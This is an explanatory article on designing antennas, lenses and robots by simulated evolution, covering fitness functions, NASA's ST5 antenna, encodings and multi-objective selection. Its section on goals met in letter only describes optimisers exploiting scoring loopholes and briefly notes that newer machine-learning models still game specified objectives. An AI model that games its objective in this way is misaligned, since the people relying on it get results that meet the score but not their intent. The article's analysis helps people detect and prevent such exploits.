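# Designing physical machines by simulated evolution, and checking them before they are built and released

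## How simulated selection produces a design

Evolutionary design is a way of designing physical machines by repeated trial and selection inside a computer. A program generates a population of candidate designs, scores each one in a simulator, discards the worst and replaces them with altered or combined copies of the better ones. After hundreds of rounds, an engineer builds the best candidate. Computer scientists call this kind of search an evolutionary algorithm. Engineers have used it to design antennas, wings and robots, and in one case researchers used it to design machines made of living frog cells.

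The algorithm alters a genotype, which is a piece of data such as a list of numbers or a small graph, and a rule called the encoding turns each genotype into a design. The search can find only designs that the encoding can produce. If the numbers describe only straight wires, for example, the search will never find a bent one. In a machine that moves, the genotype may also describe the controller, which is the program or signal that drives the moving parts. A formula called the fitness function scores each design.

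### The loop, step by step

Most searches start from random genotypes, most of which describe useless machines. A random robot body usually lies still or topples over. An engineer who already has a working design can put copies of it into the first population instead, which saves time but limits the search to similar designs.

The program then constructs each design and tries it. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux et al., 2015), a survey of the field that applies the method to robots, divides the trial into four operations. The program translates the genotype into a robot, or the part of it that is open to change; places the robot in its environment; lets it act for a set time while recording what it does; and computes a score from the record. For a walking robot, the trial might last ten simulated seconds, and the score might be the straight-line distance its centre of mass covered. The program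 can save computing time by rejecting a body with overlapping parts before simulating it, and by ending a trial early if the robot is making no progress.

The next step is selection, and the simplest rule keeps a fixed share of the population, such as the best fifth. A less strict rule gives every candidate a chance of offspring in proportion to its score, so a mediocre design occasionally reproduces. A strict rule can fill the population with near-copies of one early success, leaving little variation to select from.

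The survivors then supply the next batch of candidates. Mutation makes a small random change to a copied genotype, such as lengthening a leg by a centimetre or starting a motor's swing a little later. Recombination, also called crossover, combines pieces of two parents' genotypes, so a good hind leg and a good gait from separate lines of descent can end up in one machine. Recombination is optional, and Lipson and Pollack (2000) did not use it in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*.

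The offspring fill the empty places, and the program returns to the trial step. Each pass through this loop is called a generation. The loop ends after a fixed number of trials, or when a candidate passes a quality threshold that the engineer set beforehand.

Because the starting genotypes and every mutation are random, two runs with identical settings can produce quite different machines. Doncieux and colleagues therefore conclude that, in research, a result obtained once shows only that it is possible. Claiming that one version of the algorithm beats another requires repeating both and comparing them statistically. For an engineer who needs a single working machine, one good run is enough if the machine passes its tests. A bad run is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the encoding contains no good design or only that this run got stuck. The easiest way to find out is to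 run the search again from new random genotypes.

### One generation by hand

A search for a single number, the length of an antenna, can show how simulated selection works. A straight wire standing on a metal sheet works well as an antenna when its length is about a quarter of the radio wavelength. Radio waves travel 300 million metres per second, so at 300 MHz (300 million waves per second) each wave is one metre long, and the target length is about 25 cm.

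Here the genotype is a length *L* in centimetres. The encoding is "cut a straight wire of that length", and the fitness function is minus the distance from the 25 cm target, −|*L* − 25|, so the best possible score is zero. Suppose the random first population contains four wires.

| Length (cm) | Score | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −15 | discard |
| 18 | −7 | keep |
| 31 | −6 | keep |
| 40 | −15 | discard |

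The program copies the two survivors and mutates the copies by adding a random amount to each. Suppose it draws +5 cm for the first and −4 cm for the second. The 18 cm wire then has a 23 cm offspring and the 31 cm wire has a 27 cm offspring, and both score −2. The population is now 18, 23, 27 and 31 cm. Its average error has dropped from 10.75 cm to 4.25 cm, and its smallest error from 6 cm to 2 cm.

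In the next round, the program keeps 23 and 27. If it recombines them by taking the average, it gets 25 cm and a perfect score. That is luck, made likelier by the convenient numbers in this example. The mutation could just as well have turned 18 into 13, which scores −12, and the program would have deleted it in the next selection. Mutations have no preferred direction, and the population improves because the program keeps the ones that score well.

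The example is simpler than real problems in several ways. The search has to find only one number, the score rises smoothly toward the target from both sides, and everyone knows the answer in advance. In a real antenna search, the genotype describes a shape, an electromagnetic simulation replaces the subtraction, and nobody can say beforehand what the best design should look like. Even in this example, the scoring formula is slightly wrong. A real wire has some thickness and works best slightly short of a quarter wavelength, so the wire with the perfect score is not quite the best wire.

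### What the method needs

Simulated evolution first requires a simulator fast enough to run thousands of trials, and often many more. Lipson and Pollack's robots took about 100,000 evaluations. Doncieux and colleagues put the realistic limit for a real robot at a few hundred, because physical trials cannot be sped up and the hardware wears out and eventually breaks.

An engineer can estimate how long a search will take before starting it. A population of 200 over 300 generations, with a fresh trial for every candidate, requires 60,000 trials. At one second per trial, a single processor finishes in under 17 hours. At one minute per trial, it needs about six weeks. Testing each candidate under varied conditions requires more trials. A gripper that must pick up five objects under four kinds of lighting needs 20 trials per candidate, which would lengthen the six-week search to more than two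 years. Adding processors shortens the search almost in proportion, because the candidates in a generation can be tested independently. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims could take 300 simulated creatures through 100 generations in around three hours by spreading the trials over 32 processors.

Simulated evolution takes even more computation when each body must learn to move before it can be scored meaningfully. In *ECo-MoE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a list of 512 numbers as the genotype, which a neural network decodes into a body of bone and soft tissue on a grid 64 cells to a side. They train one controller for the whole population instead of a separate one for each body. The controller has four components, and the genotype determines how much each contributes to moving a given body. After a period of training, the program scores the designs and shifts the distribution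 from which it draws the next batch toward the better ones. This is the loop described above, with learning added to each trial. Even with a shared controller, Wang and colleagues consider evolution to require much more computation than training a controller for one fixed body, because the population keeps replacing the designs that the controller has just learned to move.

The second requirement is a goal that a program can measure without human supervision. The measure must also distinguish bad designs from slightly better ones at the start, when none of them work. If a robot scores 1 for crossing the room and 0 otherwise, every random robot scores 0, and the program has no basis for choosing among them. Distance covered is a better measure, since a robot that twitches forward two centimetres scores higher than one that lies still. Selection acts only on what the measure includes. When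 Wang and colleagues rewarded only distance on flat ground, the population converged on snake-like robots, which are fast and easy to control. Adding a reward for keeping the body off the ground produced more varied designs.

### When it is worth using

*Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021), a guide for newcomers based on 30 years of applications, discusses when the method makes sense. It is best suited to designing a machine with many parts that affect one another, where engineers have little intuition to guide them.

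Doncieux and colleagues illustrate the first condition with two robot hands. One has 20 separately controlled movements, like a human hand, and is hard to control when grasping an object. The other is an elastic bag of grains that settles around the object and stiffens when a pump draws out the air, and it is easy to control. Engineers therefore can't tell how difficult the controller will be to design until they have chosen a body, or which body is best until they have a controller for it. They usually handle this kind of dependence by dividing the machine into modules and designing each one separately. An evolutionary algorithm can instead change body and controller together and score the result as a whole. Soft robots are good candidates for this approach because a push at one point affects the entire body in ways that are hard to predict.

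An evolutionary algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best design, and its output doesn't show whether it has. Another approach is better for many jobs.

If a formula or an established design already meets the need, as with the length of a quarter-wave wire antenna, an engineer should use it. If the number of possible designs is small, a computer can try all of them and be certain to find the one that scores best in the simulator. If the body is fixed and only its behaviour has to be designed, ordinary machine learning on that one body will usually take less computation.

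Gradient methods are the main rival to simulated evolution where the simulator allows them. A gradient tells the program how each small change to the design would affect the score, so the program can choose changes that improve it without guessing. Sam Kriegman's laboratory at Northwestern University, which also produced the work of Wang and colleagues, has used this approach to design a small walking robot in seconds. Popular Science's *AI design for a 'walking' robot is a squishy purple glob* gives its speed as half a body length per second, and the robot could do little more than cross a table. Wang and colleagues accept that gradient methods are efficient but note that they have so far worked only in very simple design spaces. They may also struggle where most designs earn no score at all, or where the changes that improve the score lead away from the best design. This judgement carries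 some weight because the laboratory has worked with both approaches.

When each trial takes a lot of computing time, a method that learns from every result may be the better choice. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots made by bolting identical legs together. Two legs can connect in 435 ways, few enough to try them all, but up to five legs allow hundreds of billions of bodies, and each body tested had to learn to walk from scratch over a million simulated time steps. The team therefore used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next design to try.

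Northwestern University's press release about the same robots, *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), describes the search as an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and breeds designs, but Yu and colleagues describe no such step in their methods. The methods section is worth reading because evidence about one kind of search does not automatically apply to the other, though the two have much in common, including the risk that the simulator is wrong.

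### A short history

- 1994: Sims evolved virtual creatures out of block-like parts. ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life, counts this as the first well-known instance of evolutionary robotics. The creatures existed only in simulation.
- 2000: Lipson and Pollack 3D-printed three robots whose bodies and controllers had evolved together in a simulator.
- 2006: NASA launched three small spacecraft with an evolved antenna, which Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.
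- 2020: Kriegman and colleagues published the xenobots, tiny machines of living frog cells that follow evolved designs.
- 2026: Northwestern University announced that the modular robots of Yu and colleagues had run over grass, gravel, sand and mud. Kriegman called them the first robots to go outdoors after evolving in a computer, a description that holds only if "evolving" includes Bayesian optimization.

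### From a score to a machine

The loop ends with a high score in a simulator, and the simulator is never exactly right. Engineers call the difference between a design's simulated behaviour and the behaviour of the built machine the reality gap. Selection makes the gap more dangerous than it would be for a design drawn by hand, because an error that raises a score looks to the algorithm just like a good idea. A design that wins only because of such an error is a simulator exploit. Transfer is the outcome everyone hopes for: the built machine does what the simulator predicted. Most of the work lies in making transfer likely and finding out whether it has happened, in roughly this order:

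1. State the goal as a score that a useless machine cannot earn.
2. Choose an encoding and a search method.
3. Find out where the simulator and reality differ.
4. Steer the search toward designs that tolerate the difference.
5. Check the winning design before building anything.
6. Build prototypes and test them in stages.
7. Decide on release, that is, whether the machine may operate where its makers no longer control its surroundings or cannot be sure of getting it back.

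## Stating the goal so that the search cannot satisfy it wrongly

The first step is to state the goal as a score. This is easy to get wrong because written requirements leave out much that people take for granted. Someone who writes "design a lens" assumes the reader knows that a lens should fit in a room. Any quantity the score omits, such as the lens's length, can take an absurd value without making the score worse.

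NASA's antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), the 2006 mission of three small spacecraft, is a good case to study because the team published its formula term by term and NASA changed the requirements while the first antenna was in testing.

### From requirement to formula

Each ST5 spacecraft was about half a metre across, weighed about 25 kg and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list what the antenna had to achieve:

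- **Gain**, the strength of the signal in a given direction, of at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way round. An ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in every direction has a gain of 0 dBic.
- **Impedance match**, which determines how much of the signal bounces back where the feed line meets the antenna. Engineers measure it by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 when nothing bounces back. The limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.
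- **Size and mass** small enough to fit a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide, and to stay under 165 g.

The team combined the first two requirements in one product, which the search tried to make as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain error × gain outliers

The VSWR term changes slope as the match improves. At the receiving frequency, a ratio *v* counts as *v* + 2(*v* − 1.25) if it is above 1.25, as plain *v* between 1.25 and 1.1, and as 1.1 if it is lower. The transmitting frequency follows the same rule with 1.15 in place of 1.25, and the program multiplies the two results. Lowering the ratio by 0.1 therefore lowers the count by 0.3 when the match is poor, by 0.1 when it is fair, and not at all when it is excellent. The steep part extends slightly inside the official limits, which leaves a margin. Once both ratios reach 1.1, the search can lower F only by improving the gain.

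The program calculates the gain at 5° steps, in about 800 directions, and records the shortfall wherever the gain is under 0.5 dBic. The gain error term is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall. The 0.5 dBic target is half a decibel stricter than the requirement, to allow for errors in the simulation. The outlier term starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for every direction in which the gain is below about 0 dBic.

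The table applies the formula to four invented antennas.

| Antenna | VSWR term | Gain error | Outliers | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent match, good gain everywhere | 1.21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.21 |
| Match just inside both limits, good gain everywhere | 2.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.60 |
| Excellent match, one direction at −8.5 dBic | 1.21 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.53 |
| Excellent match, ten directions at −0.4 dBic | 1.21 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.60 |

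The third antenna has a better score than the second, even though only the second meets the requirements. This does little harm during the search, where F only has to steer the population toward better antennas. But a low F does not prove that an antenna meets the requirements, so somebody has to check the winner against each one separately.

F does not include size or mass. The team ran two algorithms, and one of them enforced the size limits by restricting where the wire could go, so it could not produce an oversized antenna. That algorithm also used a different fitness function for the same requirement, which left out VSWR and summed the squared shortfalls from a gain of 3 dBic.

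The official gain requirement was less strict than it looked. NASA had also issued a "desired" pattern, with gain rising to 4 dBic at right angles to the axis. The contractor, a laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed a conventional antenna of four helical wires to suit that pattern. The antenna did not strictly meet the official gain limit, but the mission managers accepted it. It helps to ask the customer which limits are firm before writing any of them into a formula.

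The initial design process took about 10 hours of computing, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested one, ST5-3-10, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues report that it met all the requirements, although its measured VSWR was slightly over the limits. They attributed this to the test equipment and predicted that a proper match would correct it, so the claim that it met the VSWR requirement rested on a prediction.

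### When the orbit changed

While the first antenna was going through flight qualification, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from its axis. F had not covered those angles because the original orbit did not require them, and the gain of ST5-3-10 dropped steeply near the axis.

The encoding built every antenna from four identical arms set at right angles, and that symmetry leaves no signal along the axis, so rewriting the formula alone could not have solved the problem. Linden, Hornby and colleagues therefore changed the encoding to build a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to make precisely.

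The new formula gave each angle its own target gain and weight. The target was 2 dBic out to 80° from the axis. Each decibel of shortfall added one penalty point down to 0 dBic and three points below that, so a gain of −1 dBic added 2 + 3 = 5 points before weighting. At the higher frequency, the weight was 4 at 70° but only 0.4 at 20°, so the same gain added 20 points at 70° and 2 at 20°. This fits the requirements, because an antenna with that gain would fail them at 70° and meet them comfortably at 20°.

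The team also replaced the outlier term with one that measured how much the gain varied around the full circle at each angle. The spacecraft spun about 40 times a minute, so an uneven antenna would give a signal that rose and fell with each turn. Counting bad directions did little to prevent this, because a single direction with very low gain added only 0.1 to the count, as in the third row of the table.

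NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that the team designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes within a month of the change. NASA approved one for flight after another test in the chamber at Goddard.

Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. The spacecraft flew with one of each, so the 80% figure applies to the mission. The comparison may slightly overstate the evolved design's advantage, because the contractor had tuned the conventional helical antenna for strong gain at 75° to 90° from the axis, following the older "desired" pattern.

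The team that evolved the antennas estimated that the first one took about three person-months of labour and the conventional antenna about five. These estimates come from a single project. The quick redesign is stronger evidence of an advantage for evolution, although nobody timed the contractor on the same change.

### Goals met in letter only

The ST5 team knew its subject well enough to foresee most of what could go wrong, while others found out by examining the winning design. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs surprised them. They think the most common kind of surprise is probably a gap between the goal researchers intended and the one they scored. We can't tell from the collection how common such gaps are, because the organizers picked the best stories from 90 submissions.

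The best-known example is Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, because a tall body picks up speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle force until each body had settled as low as it would go, and only then measuring its speed. For swimming, he gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so that one good push at the start was not enough.

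Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole upward while toppling head first. This lifted the block that had started lowest high into the air without a jump. Scoring the height of whichever part is lowest *at each moment* would close this loophole, because a toppling pole always has some part near the ground. Sims had measured jumps by the lowest part of the creature.

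The lens problem began as a competition among human experts at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference, which asked for a system of four lenses that would focus light of a single colour with as little blur as possible. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reprints the rules, which set a minimum glass thickness of 2 mm and state that "there is no upper limit on the size of the lens". With no such limit, an evolutionary search produced a winning system in which, according to Lehman and colleagues, one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

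They also write that it beat the human designs by a factor of two, but the lens team reported an improvement of 23%. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) gives a blur of 0.00167 mm for the evolved system, which was 23 metres long, against 0.00218 mm for the best human entry.

A size limit fixes this, and in this case it did not hurt performance. Beaulieu and colleagues had already run a search whose encoding capped every lens and every gap at 250 mm. Their best design was about 59 cm long and also beat the best human entry by 23%. A second round of evolution, starting from that design, raised the margin to 34%. The later lens's extra 22 metres gave it no visible advantage. Human designers used the loose rules too. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), an account of one solution to the same problem, acknowledges that the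 design may not be practical and that the problem did not require it to be.

### Stand-in scores in recent robot design

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, adds 26 accounts from across machine learning and argues that newer and larger models have not solved the problem. In recent searches over robot bodies, the problem tends to be less obvious. Measuring the real goal takes many resources, so the program scores a substitute that is easier to measure.

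*PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) searched for bodies that move well. Training a controller for every candidate would have been slow and would have mixed the search for a body with the search for a controller. Instead, it drove all the bodies with the same kind of fixed, wave-like signal and scored each one by how far its centre of mass travelled. To check this score, it then trained controllers for 31 bodies. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.355, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and with so few bodies even that was only borderline significant. A body that scores highest under the fixed signal could easily be mediocre once it has a trained controller.

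Evolving the controller along with the body does not remove the difficulty. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports that such searches consistently fail to select bodies for their potential. The search scores each body with whatever controller it has at the time, so a promising body can be discarded before its controller has adapted to it.

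Changing how designs are scored can expose those that depended on the old scoring. *Debate2Create* (2025) took bodies produced by competing design methods and scored them under its own procedure. Some fell over immediately or made no forward progress. After confirming that the training had run without errors, the paper concluded that the bodies themselves were unstable. Their earlier success did not carry over to another reasonable measure of the same task, although a test by a rival project with its own simulator settings doesn't show that they would fall everywhere.

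One precaution is to separate the score used to train a robot from the score used to judge it. In *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a program proposes bodies together with training rewards, the formulas from which each controller learns, while a separate task score decides which robot is better. A design can't rank higher merely because its training reward was easy to earn. The task score can still be too loose. *RoboMoRe* (2025) measures fitness as "walk distance", and it deliberately made robots roll by rewarding rotation and jump by rewarding bounces. Distance alone does not distinguish rolling or jumping from walking. That is fine for a delivery robot on an empty floor, but not for one carrying soup, which would spill.

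### Choosing among the remedies

Before using any elaborate remedy, an engineer can score a few hand-made designs, including a deliberately bad one, and see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. This check can catch errors even in a careful team's work. For a later NASA satellite, TDRS-C, Linden and colleagues wanted to encourage antenna gain up to 15.25 dBic, slightly above the required 15, but no further. Their printed formula, which the search is supposed to minimize, contains the term min(0, 15.25 − gain). This term is zero for every antenna below the target and increasingly negative above it, so it rewards only gain beyond the target, the reverse of what their text describes. The error is probably a misprint, and calculating the term for one gain below the target and one above is enough to find it.

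Hard constraints are the simplest way to exclude a known kind of absurd design. The program either rejects a design that breaks a limit or uses an encoding that cannot produce one, like the 250 mm cap on the lenses. Constraints work well for size, mass and anything else with a definite boundary, but they don't exclude faults that nobody listed. Debnath and Roy Choudhury checked every body for reach, ground clearance, mass, area of support and spacing between the feet, and only about 7% of random candidates passed. They still found that a body could pass every check and be unable to move. Rejection also treats a design that barely breaks a limit the same as one that is far outside it, which wastes information early in a search. A constraint can also stop being appropriate, as the requirement for a four-armed antenna did when the orbit changed.

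Penalties keep near misses in the search but lower their scores. Beaulieu and colleagues gave each lens a score of 1/(1 + blur), with the blur in millimetres, and divided it by the percentage of distortion whenever that exceeded the permitted 1%. A lens with 2% distortion therefore lost half its score. The best lenses' scores were within a fraction of a percent of one another, so even a tiny violation mattered. Exceeding the limit by a thousandth of a percentage point lowered a lens's score by about twice the difference between their best lens and the best human-designed one. All of their best solutions stayed within the limit.

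The weakness of penalties is that someone has to choose their size. In *Emergent Morphology*, an experiment with simulated animals, one term rewarded movement and others were meant to protect the head. Movement improved in every population, but often in ways that failed to protect the head. Some animals swung it as a counterweight or used it as a foot. If a penalty is too small, a design can score higher by incurring it than by avoiding it. If it is too large, the population becomes overly cautious. The right size also depends on the body, the length of the trial and the physics, so a penalty that worked on one project may fail on the next.

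An engineer can avoid choosing weights in advance by keeping the objectives separate. The program then looks for the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Gagné and colleagues did this for a small camera lens, with blur and estimated cost as the objectives. A search for sharpness alone had found a design that put 75% of the light from a point inside a circle of 11.7 micrometres, although the customer needed only 15. From the front, the team could pick a lens that just met the requirement and, they report, had a lower estimated cost than the experts' design. The method works best with two or three objectives. With ten, almost every design is best at some combination of them, so selection has little basis for choosing between them. As with a single formula, the search can still produce designs that are poor in ways nobody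 measured.

Watching the winner takes little effort and catches a surprising number of faults. Krcah measured a tenfold improvement, but watching the creature move showed that it was falling. A sudden jump in the scores is a good moment to look, whether the cause turns out to be the formula or an error in the simulator. However, nobody can watch 60,000 trials, and by the time the winner is on screen, the computing time has already been used. Watching is also little help with faults that can't be seen in the machine's shape or movement, such as a gap in an antenna's coverage or a hazard that nobody thought to score.

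Experts can see faults that a layperson would miss. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them at once because they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks that no one familiar with seismic data would believe.

In an optical designer's review of the camera lens, *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) compared the evolved lens with one that a human expert had designed in about 40 hours. The specification this time limited the length to 44 mm. The evolved lens met it and, as designed, was almost twice as sharp as the expert's. After simulating 20 copies of each lens with ordinary manufacturing errors, they estimated that 90% of the human-designed lenses would have a blur under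 32 micrometres, compared with under 63 micrometres for 90% of the evolved ones. The formula used to score the designs did not include ease of manufacture, whereas a human designer avoids hard-to-make shapes by habit.

An expert may also reject a good design merely because it looks strange. Lohn and colleagues thought an experienced antenna designer would probably never have produced the shape of ST5-3-10, yet it passed its gain tests. An objection is most useful when the expert can turn it into something measurable, as Thibault and colleagues did when they proposed that future searches score sensitivity to manufacturing errors as well as sharpness.

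## Choosing an encoding and a search method

After choosing the score, the engineer has to decide what the genotype contains and how the program will search. The encoding comes first because it limits what any search can find.

### What each encoding can find

The simplest encoding is a list of numbers, each setting one property of a body the engineer has already laid out. In *Co-design of trajectory and morphology for a vertical jump-climbing robot*, Xu and Hawkes (2026) evolved a robot that climbs walls by jumping. They encoded it as seven numbers: the lengths of its four links and the masses at its three inner joints. Such a list is easy to read and easy to limit. Xu and Hawkes, for instance, kept every link between 40 and 120 mm. But their search could only return chains of four links, so it could not have found a better climber with five.

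Encoding a body as a grid of blocks leaves the body plan open to evolution. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5 × 5 grid in which each cell is empty, rigid, soft, or one of two kinds of artificial muscle, giving 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, arrangements. Mutation changes individual cells, which can cut a body in two, so programs usually keep only the largest connected piece. Finer grids are unwieldy because doubling the resolution in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight, and lengthening a leg then takes many separate mutations.

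A construction program stores instructions for building the body, such as "make a leg 10 cm long, four times". One mutation to that instruction can lengthen all four legs. If a direct description listed each leg's length separately, and each length had a 10% chance of mutating, all four would change together in only one offspring in 10,000, and rarely by the same amount. Construction programs therefore tend to produce symmetrical bodies with repeated parts, and the ST5 antenna that flew came from one. However, they make small local corrections harder. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that design body and controller together, cites comparisons in which compact rules helped early in a search and direct descriptions sometimes did better later. It suggests starting with rules and switching to a direct description for the final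 adjustments.

An engineer can also have a neural network learn a compact code. The network compresses many example bodies into short lists of numbers and learns to reconstruct each body from its list. The search then alters the list. The 512 numbers in *ECo-MoE* are such a code, as is the one that Yu and colleagues searched for their modular robots. Nearby codes usually give similar bodies, which helps selection, but the network may be unable to produce bodies very different from its examples. A learned code also does not always improve the search. Song and colleagues compared one such method, MorphVAE, with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm working directly on the grid. When the program set a sensible training time for each controller, the ordinary algorithm found bodies that were about as good as MorphVAE's and more varied.

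### Robots of bars, joints and motors

Lipson and Pollack wanted an encoding with as few assumptions about the body as possible. Their genotype lists points in space, bars that connect the points, artificial neurons, and motors that each lengthen or shorten one bar according to the output of one neuron. The joints swivel freely, so a square of bars can fold, but a triangle is still rigid. This let the search make frames, hinges and legs from the same few parts. The robots had no sensors, so they repeated a pattern of movement and could not react to anything.

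Each run began with 200 machines that had no bars or neurons. Typically, none moved for several tens of generations, so they all scored zero. A machine could move only once a neuron with a changing output was connected to a bar.

For each offspring, the program changed the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection with a probability of 0.1. It split a bar or joint to make room for a new bar with a probability of 0.03, and attached a neuron to a bar or detached one with the same probability. It added or removed a loose bar or neuron with a probability of 0.01. Every offspring received at least one change.

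A machine's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to the distance it travelled, and each offspring replaced a machine chosen at random, so a good machine could be lost by bad luck. Two other combinations of selection and replacement gave equivalent results, so the exact rule seems to have mattered little here. When the team spread the work over several processors, simple machines finished their trials sooner and so reproduced more often, which introduced an unplanned kind of selection. Waiting for the whole generation to finish before selecting any parents would have prevented this.

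The simulator treated the robot as balanced at every instant and ignored momentum, which suits slow crawling. Winning robots had about 20 parts. The score did not reward symmetry, but some were symmetrical, possibly because a symmetrical robot is more likely to travel in a straight line.

A program prepared each winning design for printing by thickening its lines into solid bars and adding joints. A 3D printer then made the body in one piece, with each ball already inside its socket and thin supports that snapped at the first movement. Printing took 12 to 22 hours. A person pushed in the motors, and a small on-board computer ran the evolved network. The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so Lipson and Pollack also give distances corrected for scale.

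| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Built, corrected for scale (cm) | Built, as measured (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 |

Lipson and Pollack write that the machines faithfully reproduced their simulated behaviour. All three did move by the same mechanism as in the simulator, but the arrow and the pusher fell short of their simulated distances because they slipped on the real surface, which the simulator's friction model had not predicted. The pusher had the highest simulated score but covered only 27% of its predicted distance. An engineer who had built only the pusher would have missed the tetrahedron, which travelled furthest of the three once built.

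### Settings for the search

When the encoding is a short list of numbers, the search needs only a small population. Xu and Hawkes used nine candidates per generation and the CMA-ES algorithm, which samples candidates from a distribution around its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes that distribution toward the ones that score well. The search tried 450 bodies in 188 minutes and roughly tripled the best climbing speed. By the end, the lengths varied by less than a millimetre, so the search had converged, though not necessarily on the best body. As a check, the team scored 3,031 random bodies, and the fast ones tended to share the winner's features: a heavy middle, short end links and a long front. Searches over grids and other open-ended encodings usually need hundreds of candidates or more, because the population has to include several dissimilar bodies at once.

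Mutations that are too small make progress slow, while those that are too large destroy what made the parents good. A common starting point is one change per genotype on average. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) flip each cell of a 144-cell grid with a probability of 1/144. This leaves about 37% of copies unaltered, so their program repeats the mutation at a slightly higher rate until it produces a body that is new to the search.

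Selection steadily removes variety, but several methods can preserve it. With crowding, each offspring competes for a place with the existing design it most resembles. Quality-diversity algorithms sort designs into cells by features such as weight and number of legs, and keep the best design in each cell. A slow two-legged robot then competes only with other two-legged robots of similar weight. A simple measure of success, given in the survey by Wang and colleagues, is the sum of the best scores in all the occupied cells. A collection whose best designs score 8, 5 and 3 gets 16, which beats a single design scoring 12. The varied collection is also more useful if the chosen design performs poorly once built, because the engineer has other kinds of machine to try.

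Running the search several times independently guards against bad luck. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a good kind of body, five runs have a 67% chance of finding it at least once, ten have an 89% chance and twenty have a 99% chance.

All these choices multiply the time a search takes. A search with 100 designs, 500 generations and 20 runs needs a million trials. At 10 seconds each, they take 116 days on one processor, or 2.8 hours on a thousand. At 10 minutes each on real hardware, they take 19 years, not counting the time to build the machines. For *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) built 135 small robots by hand from standard parts in an estimated 240 hours, including repairs and testing. At that rate, a million robots would take about 200 years, working around the clock.

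### Selecting for two objectives

An engineer who keeps objectives separate instead of adding them into one score needs another way to decide which designs survive. A standard method is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. For example, if a walking robot should be both light and fast, and the population holds four designs, the program selects the four survivors from four parents and four offspring.

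| Robot | Mass (g) | Speed (cm/s) | Front | Crowding distance | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 | infinite | keep |
| B | 150 | 20 | 1 | 0.70 | discard |
| C | 160 | 22 | 1 | 0.75 | keep |
| D | 220 | 32 | 1 | 1.30 | keep |
| E | 300 | 40 | 1 | infinite | keep |
| F | 170 | 18 | 2 | not needed | discard |
| G | 240 | 30 | 2 | not needed | discard |
| H | 310 | 25 | 3 | not needed | discard |

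1. **Sort the robots into fronts.** One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. B is lighter and faster than F, so it dominates F. Nothing dominates A, B, C, D or E, and these five form front 1, the Pareto front of the group. With them set aside, nothing left dominates F or G, which form front 2. H is heavier and slower than G and goes into front 3.
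2. **Fill the places, starting with front 1.** A front that fits stays whole, and the next front takes the remaining places. Here front 1 has five robots for four places, so one must go.
3. **Measure how crowded each robot is.** The lightest and the fastest count as infinitely far from their neighbours, so they stay. For each of the others, the program takes the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of the front, and adds the results. For B, this is (160 − 100)/200 + (22 − 10)/30 = 0.70.
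4. **Discard the most crowded.** B and C are nearly the same robot, and B has the smaller distance.
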